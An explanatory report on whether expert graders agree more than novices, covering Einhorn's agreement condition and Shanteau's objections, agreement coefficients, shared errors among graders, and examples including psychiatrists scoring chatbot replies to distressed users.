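# Does greater expertise produce greater agreement among graders?

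## What do expertise and agreement mean when people grade?

Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which different people give the same scores to the same work. Researchers measure it when scores depend on judgment, such as when examiners mark essays, radiologists read scans or, more recently, people grade answers written by AI systems. Developers use these grades to train and test language models. Often there is no answer key, meaning a set of correct scores established independently of the graders. People then tend to treat agreement as a sign of skill, because they expect those who know a subject to reach the same view of it. The psychologist Hillel Einhorn made agreement a condition of expertise in 1974, but other psychologists have disputed this.

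Suppose a user tells a company's chatbot that life no longer seems worth the effort, and four people score the chatbot's reply from 1 to 5 for how clearly it sets out the limits of what a chatbot can do. Two are psychiatrists, who give it a 4 and a 2. The other two are crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online and have no clinical training, and both give it a 4. The company has no answer key, so the person running the evaluation has to decide which pair to believe.

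The psychiatrists' split is realistic. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists score 360 chatbot answers to mental health messages. On this same criterion, one psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that another had scored 4. Interviews showed that this was because the stricter psychiatrist wanted the chatbot to remind the user explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional, while the more lenient one was satisfied if the reply did not present itself as therapy and suggested professional help. In this kind of disagreement, graders apply coherent but different standards.

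Still, the evaluator will be inclined to trust the crowd workers more because they agree, which she can tell from the scores alone. Her trust in agreement has some basis, since everyone who knows the answer to a question with one right answer will agree. But people can also agree on a wrong answer. In *Criteria for performance evaluation*, Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009) give the example of mental arithmetic, where people who use the same rounding shortcut can arrive at the same wrong product. The two crowd workers may likewise both have responded to the reply's kind tone, which has nothing to do with the criterion. That would be a shared error, a mistake or irrelevant cue common to several graders, which raises their agreement without making their scores more accurate. If the psychiatrists had agreed and the crowd workers had not, she would have been inclined to trust the psychiatrists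 for the same weak reason.

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three experts answered questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. At least two of the three agreed on 83% of the questions, and the researchers took this as a reason to be more confident in their test set. But on the long-answer questions, the answers of the language models being tested overlapped more than the experts' answers did. If agreement alone justified confidence, we should trust the models' long answers more than the experts', which served as the reference.

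### Agreement, self-consistency and accuracy

Agreement is how closely different graders' scores for the same items match. Self-consistency is how closely one grader's scores match when that person grades the same items again. Accuracy is how closely a grader's scores match the correct ones, where correct ones exist. In the invented example below, five graders each scored four answers twice, and an answer key is included so that all three can be measured.

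| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct score | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Ana | 4, 4 | 5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Ben | 4, 4 | 5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Carla | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Dev | 4, 4 | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Eva | 1, 3 | 4, 2 | 2, 4 | 5, 3 |

Ana and Ben always give the same scores as each other, and the same scores again when they regrade, but they are two points off on every answer. Carla is right every time but agrees poorly with Dev, because Dev is consistently wrong. Dev is as self-consistent as Carla. Eva's two scores for an answer are always two points apart but average to exactly the right score, so she is highly accurate only when she grades each answer twice and her scores are averaged.

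Without the top row, Ana and Ben look like the best graders in the table, and an evaluator would have no basis for picking Carla over Dev. Asking the graders to score a second time would reveal only Eva's inconsistency. Tinsley and Weiss (1975), in *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments*, pointed out that three raters can each be stable over time while disagreeing completely with one another. They also warned that graders may remember their first scores if the second round follows soon after.

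### Who counts as an expert

In this report, an expert, or specialist, is a grader with training or long practice in the field being graded. A novice, usually a student, has little training in the field, and a lay grader has none. Studies separate these groups in four ways, and the choice affects what their results mean.

Researchers identify experts in four ways. Some go by credentials, as Jafari and colleagues did when they recruited certified psychiatrists. Others count years of practice or rely on peer nomination. Hoffman (2023), in *Identifying Experts for the Design of Human-Centered Systems*, describes a peer nomination project at American electric utilities in which managers named the people everyone went to with a particular problem, such as rebuilding a turbine. Others measure accuracy, which requires some kind of answer key. Weather forecasting has one because forecasts can be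 checked against the actual weather, and forecasting offices routinely score each forecaster by how much their forecasts improve on a guess from climate records alone.

Years of practice are the easiest of these to collect, but they are a weak indicator of skill. Hoffman traces the popular ten-year rule to studies of famous composers and chess masters, and the figure is an average, with wide differences between individuals. It also came from looking back over the careers of people who had succeeded. Larrick and Feiler (2015) observe in *Expertise in Decision Making* that people with early talent are the ones encouraged to continue, and that some chess players became grandmasters in about 3,000 hours, well short of the usual 10,000. Hours in a job also include time spent on other tasks. Above all, people stop improving. A doctor who sees only elementary cases for 10,000 hours levels off, and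 a person can stay at the level of a competent journeyman for the rest of a career.

Experience improves judgment only when people can find out whether they were right. Larrick and Feiler hold that skill in judgment develops through quick, accurate feedback on a predictable task. Their counterexample is the astrologer, who may reason about the stars with perfect consistency for decades while making predictions that bear no relation to events. People who grade essays or chatbot replies rarely learn afterwards that a particular score was wrong, so in this respect they are more like astrologers than forecasters.

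Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether experts with higher standing are more accurate. In six workshops, 123 life-science professionals rated themselves and each other from 0 to 10 on how well they would answer factual questions from their own field, then answered between five and ten such questions. The ratings correlated strongly with years of experience (0.49 to 0.84) but hardly at all with accuracy. Before any discussion, the correlation between people's standing and the size of their errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 across the workshops (a negative value means that more respected people were more accurate), and none of the values was statistically significant. The groups had at most 25 people and four of the six correlations were negative, so the study may have missed a modest link. Estimating facts is also different from grading. Still,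 the result suggests that reputation and length of service are poor guides to accuracy, and Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to find accurate people is to test them.

Peer nomination has another drawback in studies of agreement. People may well nominate colleagues who think as they do, and a panel chosen that way will agree for reasons that have little to do with skill. Hoffman advises combining at least two and ideally three kinds of evidence before calling anyone an expert.

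### What the coefficients measure

An agreement coefficient is a single number that summarises how well graders' scores match. Four kinds appear again and again in this literature.

A correlation measures how closely two graders' scores rise and fall together across the items. A constant gap between the scores doesn't affect it, so if one grader always scores exactly two points lower than the other, the correlation is still a perfect 1.

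Kappa measures agreement on labels such as "safe" and "unsafe". It corrects the share of items on which graders chose the same label for the share they would match on by chance, given how often each grader uses each label: kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance). A kappa of zero means the graders agreed no more often than they would by chance. For ordered scales, weighted versions of kappa penalize small disagreements less than large ones.

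Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). It can be used with any number of graders, missing scores and several types of scale. It can fall below zero simply because some graders are consistently harsher than others.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items. It is low when graders differ widely about each item or when the items hardly differ from one another. An analyst must also choose whether to count differences in graders' severity as error, and whether the ICC should describe one grader's scores or the panel's average.

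Tinsley and Weiss show how much these choices can matter with an invented case in which three judges rate ten counsellors for empathy on a nine-point scale. The first judge uses the numbers 1 to 5, the second 3 to 7 and the third 5 to 9. All three put the counsellors in the same order, but no two judges give any counsellor the same number. The ICC is 1.00 if the analyst ignores the difference in severity and 0.18 if the analyst counts it as error. The 1.00 is enough for someone who only needs to rank the counsellors, but not for someone who needs to know whether a counsellor passes a fixed mark.

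Real ratings show the same pattern. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters judged language models' replies to a user with growing delusions. For the main outcome, alpha was 0.76, the ICC for a single rater was 0.82, and the ICC for the average of the four was 0.95. All three figures describe the same panel, but someone who saw them in three different papers would think the first panel agreed least and the third agreed most.

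The ICC for an average rises with the number of graders. If r is the ICC for one grader, the ICC for the average of k graders is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). For the pooled scores of the three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study, the ICC was 0.27 for one grader and 0.52 for the average of all three. The average of ten such psychiatrists would reach about 0.79, even if they agreed with each other no more than these three did.

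Agreement also depends on what is being graded. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), the same five experts graded the work of AI models and the work of doctors. Their ICC for the Western diagnosis was 0.96 on the models' output and 0.82 on the doctors', and for the prescription's ingredients it was 0.91 and 0.67. Because the graders were the same, their level of expertise can't explain the difference. The models' answers probably varied more in quality, which would explain at least part of it, since larger differences in quality are easier to agree about.

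In extreme cases, an agreement coefficient can fall to around zero even though the graders agree almost all the time. If two people each label 100 answers, marking 95 as safe and 5 as unsafe, and never mark the same answer as unsafe, they agree on 90. Chance alone would give them 90.5 on average, so kappa is slightly below zero. *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training* (2026) reports a similar result. Experts checked whether a simulated patient had kept to its script. Nearly every reply had, so there was little to tell apart and the agreement coefficient was close to zero.

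For these reasons, a kappa of 0.6 from one study cannot be ranked against an ICC of 0.8 from another. Even two values of the same coefficient are hard to compare when the items differ.

### Two questions that people run together

How much the experts in a field agree is a separate question from whether they agree more than novices or lay graders would on the same task. A study can answer one without answering the other. In Jafari and colleagues' study, three psychiatrists agreed poorly about chatbot replies. The study had no lay graders, so it doesn't show whether they would have agreed better or worse. Replies to people in distress may be hard for anyone to score, and untrained people might have agreed even less.

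To find out whether experts agree more than non-experts, researchers have to give both groups the same items and scale and compute the same coefficient for each. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) did roughly this in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, where experts and crowd workers annotated the same 200 conversations for empathy. The experts' alpha ranged from 0.29 on one aspect of empathy to 0.78 on another, but they were more reliable overall than the crowd workers, so the low figure is misleading on its own. This doesn't show that the experts were also more accurate, because there was no answer key to check their ratings against.

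The evaluator with her four scores is worse off, because she cannot answer either question from a single reply. Her two crowd workers might both have given a 4 because they share a standard, share an error, or give nearly everything a 4. If they give nearly everything a 4, they will keep matching on most replies, but their kappa may still be near zero.

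## Why did Einhorn make agreement a condition of expertise, and why did Shanteau object?

In *Expert Judgment: Some Necessary Conditions and an Example* (1974), Einhorn proposed conditions that a person must meet to count as an expert, including being self-consistent and agreeing with other experts. His argument is about situations like the evaluator's, in which people depend on expert judgment and have no answer key to check it against.

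He treated judgment as a series of steps. A pathologist who rates how severe a disease looks on a slide has to pick out the features that matter, measure how much of each is there, and weigh them against one another to reach an overall rating. Einhorn expected experts to resemble one another at every step, which gives the following argument:

1. Experts pick out the same features of an item as relevant.
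2. They measure those features alike, and each of them would get the same measurements on a second look.
3. They give the features similar weights when they combine them into an overall score.
4. So experts' overall scores for the same item should agree.

The conclusion follows from the premises because people who apply the same weights to the same amounts get the same total. Training makes the premises plausible, since if specialists in a field know which cells matter on a slide, everyone trained in that field should look for those cells. On this view, when supposed experts sharply contradict one another, we have reason to doubt that they are experts, because some of them must be incompetent or biased by ideology or private interests.

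Einhorn made agreement necessary for expertise but not sufficient. Measurement theory treats reliability as the same kind of condition for validity. Wright and colleagues explain that judgments must be reliable to be valid, but that reliability doesn't guarantee validity. Ana and Ben, whose grades in the earlier table match but are inaccurate, would pass Einhorn's test of agreement.

The second premise includes self-consistency because people who don't agree with themselves can't reliably agree with anyone else. Experts are often inconsistent. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes a study in which 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure from 45 written cases, five of which they saw twice. In 62% of the repeats, a doctor's two estimates were within 10 percentage points, but in 13% they were more than 20 points apart.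 Inconsistency that large would by itself cause some disagreement between doctors.

The third premise is less secure than it looks, since graders can agree without it. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, derived the correlation between two judges from the number of features (they call them cues), how strongly the features correlate with one another, how far the judges differentiate between them, the weights the judges use, and how reliable the judges are. A simple invented case shows why the correlation between features matters so much. Suppose two people grade chatbot replies for overall quality. One puts 80% of the weight on factual accuracy and 20% on clear writing, and the other does the reverse. Both measure the two features perfectly, and the features vary equally across the replies. If accuracy and clarity correlate at ρ, the correlation between the graders'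 overall scores is

(2ab + (a² + b²)ρ) / (a² + b² + 2abρ), with a = 0.8 and b = 0.2.

If accuracy and clarity are unrelated, the graders' scores correlate at 0.47. If accuracy and clarity correlate at 0.5, the graders' scores correlate at 0.79, and if they correlate at 0.9, the scores correlate at 0.96. The two graders have opposite priorities in all three cases, but someone who saw only the 0.96 would assume they had the same ones. The difference would be obvious only on replies that are accurate but badly written, or well written but wrong. So close agreement between experts doesn't show that they share a standard.

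### The three pathologists

Einhorn's example was a study of three pathologists who examined biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They rated features of the tissue on each slide and then rated the overall severity of the disease. They disagreed a good deal. Shanteau later summarised their agreement as a mean correlation of 0.55, so one pathologist's ratings accounted for only about 30% of the variation in another's.

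This example is awkward for someone who holds that experts must agree. It could mean that the pathologists were less expert than their profession supposed, or that the condition is too strict, and we can't tell which from the agreement figure. But Einhorn also had a record of how long the patients lived, and most evaluators have nothing comparable.

He had reported that comparison in *Expert Measurement and Mechanical Combination* (1972). The pathologists' overall severity ratings had almost no correlation with survival time. But when Einhorn combined their ratings of the separate features in a regression equation, using the weights that best fit the outcome, the equation did predict survival. The title summarizes his conclusion that experts should measure the features and a formula should combine the measurements.

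The pathologists had identified features that mattered and measured them well enough to be useful, but they went wrong in combining them. Comparing them with a regression equation is somewhat unfair, because the equation gets its weights from the survival times, whereas the pathologists were rating the severity of what they saw. A doctor can judge a tumour's severity correctly and still predict survival poorly.

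Even so, the result shows why Einhorn was right not to treat agreement as sufficient for expertise. If the three pathologists had learned to give identical severity ratings but still combined the features as they had before, they would have agreed perfectly on a number that barely predicted survival. The evaluator could not have detected this problem from their scores.

A later study of the same disease supports the idea that experts agree on the whole when they agree on its parts. Holman, Matz and colleagues (1983), in *Inter-observer variation in the histopathological reporting of Hodgkin's disease*, compared nine pathologists' classifications of the disease with their judgments of the features used to classify it. The pathologists agreed relatively easily on whether nodules and lacunar cells (a distinctive kind of abnormal cell) were present, and as a result they agreed best on the type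 of the disease defined by those features. This helps explain why experts agree, though it doesn't show that their classifications were correct.

### Shanteau and Weiss's objections

The psychologist James Shanteau thought researchers were wrong to expect experts to agree. In *What Does It Mean When Experts Disagree?* (2001), he noted that they had been expressing dismay at disagreement among experts since the 1950s. If two financial experts assess the same investment and make different recommendations, we start to wonder whether they are as skilled as they claim. Shanteau argued that this reaction comes from misunderstanding the work experts do. He and David Weiss, who later led the study of mental arithmetic, then criticized the use of agreement as a criterion of expertise in *The Vice of Consensus and the Virtue of Consistency* (2004).

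Mellers and colleagues point out that both Einhorn and his critics expected good judges to treat like cases alike and different cases differently. Weiss and Shanteau built their own measure, the CWS index, on those two properties, but they rejected Einhorn's further requirement that experts agree with one another.

One of their objections, as Weiss and colleagues later summarised it, is that people may agree on poor answers. This alone doesn't refute Einhorn, because he never claimed that agreement was sufficient for expertise. But it does count against the common practice of substituting the consensus answer for the correct one, as an evaluator does when scoring each grader by closeness to the panel's average. Weiss and colleagues trace this practice partly to Einhorn's paper.

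The evidence on how often the practice goes wrong is mixed. Weiss, one of the critics of consensus, led a study in which 20 college students did sums and multiplications in their heads under time pressure. The researchers ranked the students by how close their answers came to the correct ones, and again by how close they came to the group's average answers. The two rankings correlated highly, as they did for 12 experienced golfers putting toward a target. Consensus therefore did a good job of picking out the better performers.

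These conditions were favourable, though, because students who add under pressure will often miss in different directions, so their errors tend to cancel and the average lands near the truth. Weiss and colleagues describe consensus as a "silver standard" that works "when the group knows what it is doing", but the evaluator has no independent way of knowing whether her group does.

In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) analysed data from structured expert judgment, a method in which experts estimate uncertain quantities and researchers compare the estimates with the true values. Agreement among the experts did not predict how well their panel performed. Estimating an unknown quantity is different from grading a piece of work, but in both tasks people can agree on a wrong answer.

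Another objection is that a pioneer may be right when everyone else is wrong. Suppose that only Ana, Ben and Carla had graded the four answers in the earlier table. Carla's scores are all correct, but they correlate at −0.45 with Ana's and Ben's. A manager who kept the graders who agreed would have dropped the most accurate one.

A defender of Einhorn can reply that his condition concerns agreement among experts. If Ana and Ben are wrong about everything, they aren't experts, so Carla's disagreement with them doesn't count against her. This reply saves the condition but means we can't use it to find experts, because we would have to know who they were before checking whether Carla agreed with them. The critics have a similar problem. Weiss and colleagues concede that an analyst has to presume to know who the experts are before checking whether their index picks them out, a circularity they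 call apparently unavoidable in the early stages of research.

Shanteau and Weiss also objected that people often consult experts on questions that nobody has settled. Shanteau and his co-authors wrote in *Performance-based assessment of expertise* (2002) that answer keys are rare in the fields where experts work, and that this is why we need experts there. If everyone competent already knew the answer, a client could look it up. So the cases that reach experts are likely to be harder to agree about than typical cases in their field.

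Some of these questions do have one right answer, but the evidence isn't good enough to show what it is. The philosophers Martini and Sprenger give the example of conservation biologists who disagree over the population size of an endangered species. There is a definite number of animals, but two careful biologists who rely on different surveys may reach different estimates, and at least one of them will be wrong without having been incompetent. Both may still be far better judges than anyone else we could ask. Einhorn's condition makes more sense if "expert" means someone who gets the right answer than if it means the best judge available.

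Experience can even make experts disagree more. *Experts learn to disagree* presents a mathematical model of people who learn from the results of their own decisions, some of which bring more feedback than others. In hiring, for example, a manager who takes on an applicant finds out how good that person is, but a manager who turns one away usually never does. If one manager has an early bad experience with a certain kind of applicant, she may stop hiring them and so see nothing that might change her mind, while a colleague whose first such hire went well keeps hiring them. After twenty years, both are highly experienced but disagree more than when they started. In the model, experts' opinions diverge, and they become increasingly biased toward the options that bring less feedback.

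The model shows how experience could produce disagreement, but not how often it does. It also supports Einhorn in one respect, because if the two managers' opinions about these applicants contradict each other, at least one manager has learned something false, and their disagreement reveals a failure of knowledge. But the model undermines the assumption that long practice will eventually bring people to the same view.

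### What survives of Einhorn's condition

Suppose that an answer has one correct score and that two graders each come within half a point of it. Their scores can't then be more than a point apart. More generally, if the correct score is t and the graders give a and b, then

|a − b| ≤ |a − t| + |b − t|.

The gap between two graders can never be larger than their errors added together. So if everyone is accurate, everyone agrees, and it doesn't matter whether they look at the same features or give them the same weights. Here Einhorn's conclusion is safer than the premises he used to reach it. (A correlation or kappa may still be low if the answers barely differ in quality, but the scores themselves will be close.)

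The inequality also sets a minimum error when graders disagree. If two graders give the same answer a 4 and a 1, their errors add up to at least three points, so at least one of them is off by 1.5 points or more, whatever their credentials. The gap doesn't show which of them is wrong, and graders can agree without being right, as in the example of Ana and Ben.

The objections leave intact Einhorn's point that disagreement over a question with one right answer means somebody is wrong, but they show that it doesn't follow that the people involved lack expertise. A pioneer may break with her colleagues over such a question because the colleagues are mistaken. If biologists give different figures for the same population, at least one figure must be wrong, even if no one is to blame.

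The inequality also assumes a single t. The psychiatrists who scored chatbot replies disagreed about what a reply must do to set out its limits. If a reply deserves a 2 on the strict reading and a 4 on the lenient one, two psychiatrists can each score it correctly by their own standards and still differ by two points. Einhorn could say that they differ over which features count, so one of them must have the wrong standard. That is reasonable if there is a clinical guideline for what such a reply must contain. If there is nothing of the kind and both readings are defensible, the demand that experts agree is no longer justified.

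In practice it can be hard to tell whether a question has one correct answer. The Pathologist's *Dubious Diagnoses* reports on a study in which pathologists from eight US states interpreted breast biopsies, and researchers compared their diagnoses with those of an expert panel. The pathologists matched the panel on 96% of invasive cancer cases but on only 48% of atypia cases, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous. They rated 17% of the atypia cases as more serious than the panel had and the other 35% as less serious. They also disagreed with the panel more often on cases they called difficult or borderline.

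Einhorn's followers could say that these doctors are experts on invasive cancer but much less expert on atypia. Shanteau's could say that atypia has no sharp boundary, so competent people will draw the line in different places. The figures fit both accounts and don't show which is right, because the reference diagnosis was itself the consensus of a panel. The study therefore measured agreement with other experts rather than with an independently established diagnosis. The disagreement matters for the patient either way, since her treatment depends on which pathologist reads the slide.

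An evaluator can sometimes do better than this by changing the instructions. She could ask the two psychiatrists to agree on one reading of the criterion and then separately score a fresh set of replies. If their scores come together, they were probably applying different criteria before. If the scores are still two points apart, at least one psychiatrist is a point or more away from the score that the agreed reading requires.

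## When does agreement show that graders are accurate?

Agreement is good evidence of accuracy when graders make their mistakes independently. If two people add up a long bill separately and reach the same total, they are probably both right, because separate slips rarely produce the same wrong figure. Matching totals are much weaker evidence if both people misread the same smudged digit. We can calculate how much graders of a given accuracy should agree if their errors are independent, and how far shared errors can raise agreement above that level.

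### Independent errors

Suppose two graders score the same items. Let a grader's accuracy, a, be the correlation between their scores and the correct ones, so that someone who is always one point too harsh still counts as perfectly accurate. After rescaling every set of scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, we can split each grader's score into a part that follows the correct score t and an error that is unrelated to it:

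score₁ = a₁t + error₁

score₂ = a₂t + error₂

The correlation between the graders is the average product of their two scores. Multiplying out gives four terms. The term in t² averages to a₁a₂, and the two terms that pair t with an error average to zero. If the errors are also unrelated to each other, the last term averages to zero as well, which leaves

r = a₁a₂

Two graders who each correlate at 0.8 with the truth should therefore correlate at only 0.64 with each other, because both graders' errors lower the correlation. This makes modest agreement less alarming. If two equally accurate graders correlate at 0.55, as Einhorn's pathologists did on average, each correlates with the truth at √0.55, or about 0.74.

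The estimate depends on the graders being equally accurate. A correlation of 0.55 would also arise if one had an accuracy of 0.95 and the other 0.58, and we couldn't tell from the scores which was which. With three graders whose errors are independent, we can calculate each one's accuracy, because r₁₂r₁₃/r₂₃ = a₁². If the three correlations are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, the accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, or the negatives of these if all three graders are scoring backwards.

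### Yes-or-no decisions

Now suppose that two graders label answers "correct" or "incorrect", and that each has the same probability p of being right about any answer. They agree when both are right, which happens with probability p², and when both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − p)². So

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If two graders choose between two labels and make errors independently, they agree on 82% of the answers when each is right 90% of the time, and on 58% when each is right 70% of the time. They also agree on 58% when each is right only 30% of the time, because swapping every label turns right answers into wrong ones without changing how often the graders agree. An evaluator who infers accuracy from agreement is therefore assuming that her graders do better than chance, which is usually a safe assumption but can't be justified by the agreement rate alone.

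With more than two labels, two graders can both be wrong and still disagree. Lehner (2015), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Automated Classification Systems Using Only Expert Ratings*, gives the formula for N labels when every wrong label is equally likely:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²/(N − 1)

In his worked example, four raters sort ten cases into four categories and agree in 20 of the 60 possible pairings. Solving for p gives an accuracy of 50%. But p = 0 also solves the equation, because raters who were always wrong and spread their answers evenly over the three wrong labels would also agree a third of the time. If agreement had been any higher, only one solution would have remained. The same high agreement is thus better evidence of accuracy when raters choose among several labels than when they choose between two.

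Labels from mediocre raters can still be informative when combined. In one of the ten cases, three raters chose category C and one chose D. Lehner combined their labels with Bayes' rule, using the raters' estimated accuracy of 50% and an estimate of how common each category was, and put the probability of C at 86%. Kappa for the whole set was 0.11, far below the 0.7 he gives as the usual threshold for treating expert labels as an answer key.

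All this assumes that no wrong label is more tempting than the others. If two graders choose independently among four labels, are right half the time, and always choose the same wrong label when they are mistaken, they will agree on 50% of the items. Graders whose mistakes were evenly spread would have to be right 68% of the time to agree that often. Lehner proved that, when graders choose independently and each case has one right answer, expected agreement reliably rises with expected accuracy only if every grader is equally accurate on every case and all wrong labels are equally likely. Otherwise, one can always construct a panel that is less accurate but agrees more. He points out that people seem to assume this relationship whenever they use a high kappa to justify treating expert labels as correct.

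### Shared error

If graders share errors, the last of the four terms in the earlier multiplication no longer averages to zero. For two graders of equal accuracy, errors make up 1 − a² of the variance in each one's scores. If c is the correlation between their errors, then

r = a² + (1 − a²)c

Two graders with an accuracy of 0.5 whose errors correlate at 0.6 will agree on 70% of items (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70). Two graders with an accuracy of 0.8 and independent errors will agree on only 64%. Choosing the pair with higher agreement would therefore mean choosing the less accurate graders.

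Here are four pairs of graders who would all correlate at 0.55:

| Accuracy of each grader | Correlation of their errors | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | −1 | 0.55 |
| 0.74 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The top row is the highest accuracy that two equally accurate graders can have at this level of agreement, because no correlation can fall below −1. In general, a² cannot exceed (1 + r)/2, so two graders whose grades correlate at 0.2 can't both have an accuracy above 0.77. There is no matching lower limit, because graders can agree entirely on the basis of something irrelevant, as the bottom row illustrates.

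### Two schools of thought

Errors may be shared within part of a panel and not across the whole of it. Suppose six experts belong to two schools of thought, three in each. Within a school their scores correlate at 0.9, and across schools at 0.2. The six experts make 15 pairs, of which 6 are within a school and 9 are across, so the mean correlation is

(6 × 0.9 + 9 × 0.2)/15 = 0.48

An evaluator who saw only this mean of 0.48 and assumed independent errors would estimate everyone's accuracy at about 0.69. If graders were equally accurate and their errors were independent, every pair would have about the same correlation. No pair here has a correlation close to 0.48, so she could have seen from the full set of correlations that her assumption was wrong.

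She could not have used it to decide whom to believe. If the correct scores matched one school's average, its members would have an accuracy of 0.97 and the other school's members 0.21. If they matched the average of all six experts, everyone's accuracy would be 0.75. Both schools could also be badly wrong, or they could be applying different standards, as the psychiatrists were.

The mean also depends on which experts the evaluator recruits. It would be 0.67 with five experts from one school and one from the other, and 0.9 with all six from one school, as could happen if its members nominated one another.

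### Why graders' scores resemble each other

The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, describes each grader by the weights they put on the cues, or features, of an item. In this model, the correlation between two graders is

r = G × R₁ × R₂

G is the correlation the two graders' scores would have if each grader applied their own weights with perfect consistency. R₁ and R₂ measure how consistently each grader applies those weights. The full equation has another term for agreement that the listed cues don't explain, which matters if both graders respond to something the analyst left out.

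If accuracy and clarity correlate at 0.5, G is 0.79 for the two graders from the previous section who had opposite priorities. If each grader's consistency is 0.9, their grades will correlate at 0.79 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.64.

An equation of the same form gives a grader's accuracy if we replace the second grader's scores with the correct ones. Inconsistency therefore lowers both agreement and accuracy. Graders also agree less when they use cues differently, but two people can rely on different cues and both be fairly accurate, as when one doctor goes by a scan and another by a blood test. So low agreement is more worrying if the graders also give different scores when they grade the same items again.

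Broomell and Budescu analysed a model of this kind and found that, over most of the range they examined, correlation among the cues affected agreement more than similarity in the graders' weights did. In one simulation, they created four groups of 1,000 experts, each group with its own way of weighting eight cues that correlated at 0.5. All the experts agreed on which four cues mattered most but ranked them differently. The similarity between two experts' weights made little difference to how well their judgments correlated.

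They also tested the model on 16 self-described baseball experts, all of whom played in fantasy leagues. Each expert judged the worth of unnamed players from four or five statistics, and repeated 20 of the judgments a few days later so that the researchers could measure consistency. The experts were in four groups, which saw different statistics:

| Mean correlation among the statistics | Agreement the model predicted | Agreement observed |
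|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The model ranked the groups correctly by agreement, and its predictions were within 0.08 for every group. Agreement was highest where the statistics were most closely correlated and lowest where they were least correlated. The two middle groups were in the opposite order from the one expected from the cues alone, but the model ranked them correctly because it also included the experts' weights and consistency. With only 16 people in four groups, the experiment is better evidence for the model as a whole than for the claim that cues matter most.

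The baseball figures also allow a rough check for shared error. The experts' judgments correlated with the players' actual value at 0.66 on average. If their errors had been independent, their judgments would have correlated with each other at about 0.66², or 0.44. The actual figures were between 0.61 and 0.88. Some of this excess probably arose because everyone in a group saw the same few statistics and nobody could draw on private knowledge of a player. Broomell and Budescu's analysis gave little support to the idea that experts agree mainly because they are accurate.

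Professional forecasters can be in the same position. Broomell and Budescu cite a 1985 study by Ashton and Ashton in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine estimated how many advertising pages it had sold in each year from 1965 to 1978. They all worked from the same five pieces of information, including the number of liquor advertisements in a given quarter. Their forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average, which would imply an accuracy of 0.77 if their errors were independent. There is little reason to assume that they were, because the forecasters had the same information. If those five figures were misleading in a particular year, they could have misled all 13 forecasters.

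Cooke also examined how much experts in his structured expert judgment data tended to do well or badly on the same questions. He found a modest dependence between experts in how close their best estimates were to the true values, so their errors were not fully independent.

### Items that mislead most people

Graders can make the same errors because some answers are deceptive. Suppose that 90 out of 100 answers are so easy that every grader labels them correctly, but every grader mislabels the other 10. The graders are right 90% of the time but always agree. If every answer were equally difficult, we would expect graders with the same accuracy to agree 82% of the time.

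Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, studied items like these. People working alone judged which of two irregular lines was longer, or which of two shapes was larger. Koriat deliberately included many pairs on which most people choose wrongly. For lines, participants were right only about 26% of the time on these misleading pairs, compared with about 81% on the ordinary pairs. The yes-or-no formula suggests that two participants would agree on about 62% of the misleading pairs and 69% of the ordinary ones. An evaluator would struggle to tell misleading items from ordinary ones by a gap that small.

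Koriat paired participants after they had answered and took the answer of whichever member was more confident. On ordinary items, this answer was right 86% of the time, compared with 82% for the better member of the pair. On misleading items, it was right only 20% of the time, compared with 27% for the better member. Confidence can also mislead on general knowledge questions. For example, someone who thinks the capital of Australia is Sydney is likely to be more confident than someone who correctly answers Canberra.

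Koriat proposes that people answer from a pool of impressions and associations that they largely share with others. If most of what comes to mind favours one answer, they choose it and feel confident, whether or not it is right. This would explain why participants were more confident in an answer when more of the others chose it, even though nobody had told them what others chose. Repeating the test a week later didn't fix the problem either. Across the two sessions, participants were right about 23% of the time on the misleading lines, and counting only whichever of their two answers to each line they were more confident in lowered this to 21%.

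These participants were not experts, and Koriat selected the misleading items on purpose. On items typical of their field, such as comparisons of the areas of European countries, confidence was a useful guide. How much an evaluator should worry therefore depends on how many of her items are misleading, and she can't find that out from her graders' agreement or confidence. She could include a few items whose correct scores she knows, especially ones that look better or worse than they are.

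### Information that influences everyone

Graders may also share an error because somebody has told them the same thing. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) describes an early experiment by Itiel Dror and a colleague. Fingerprint examiners looked again at prints they had already judged, but now believed that the suspect had either confessed or had a verified alibi. They changed 17% of their earlier judgments. The experiment had only six examiners, and some of their inconsistency may have had other causes. But researchers have since found similar effects in other forensic fields, including toxicology and bloodstain analysis. For example, DNA analysts who knew that one of the suspects had accepted a plea bargain reached different opinions about the same mixture from analysts who didn't know.

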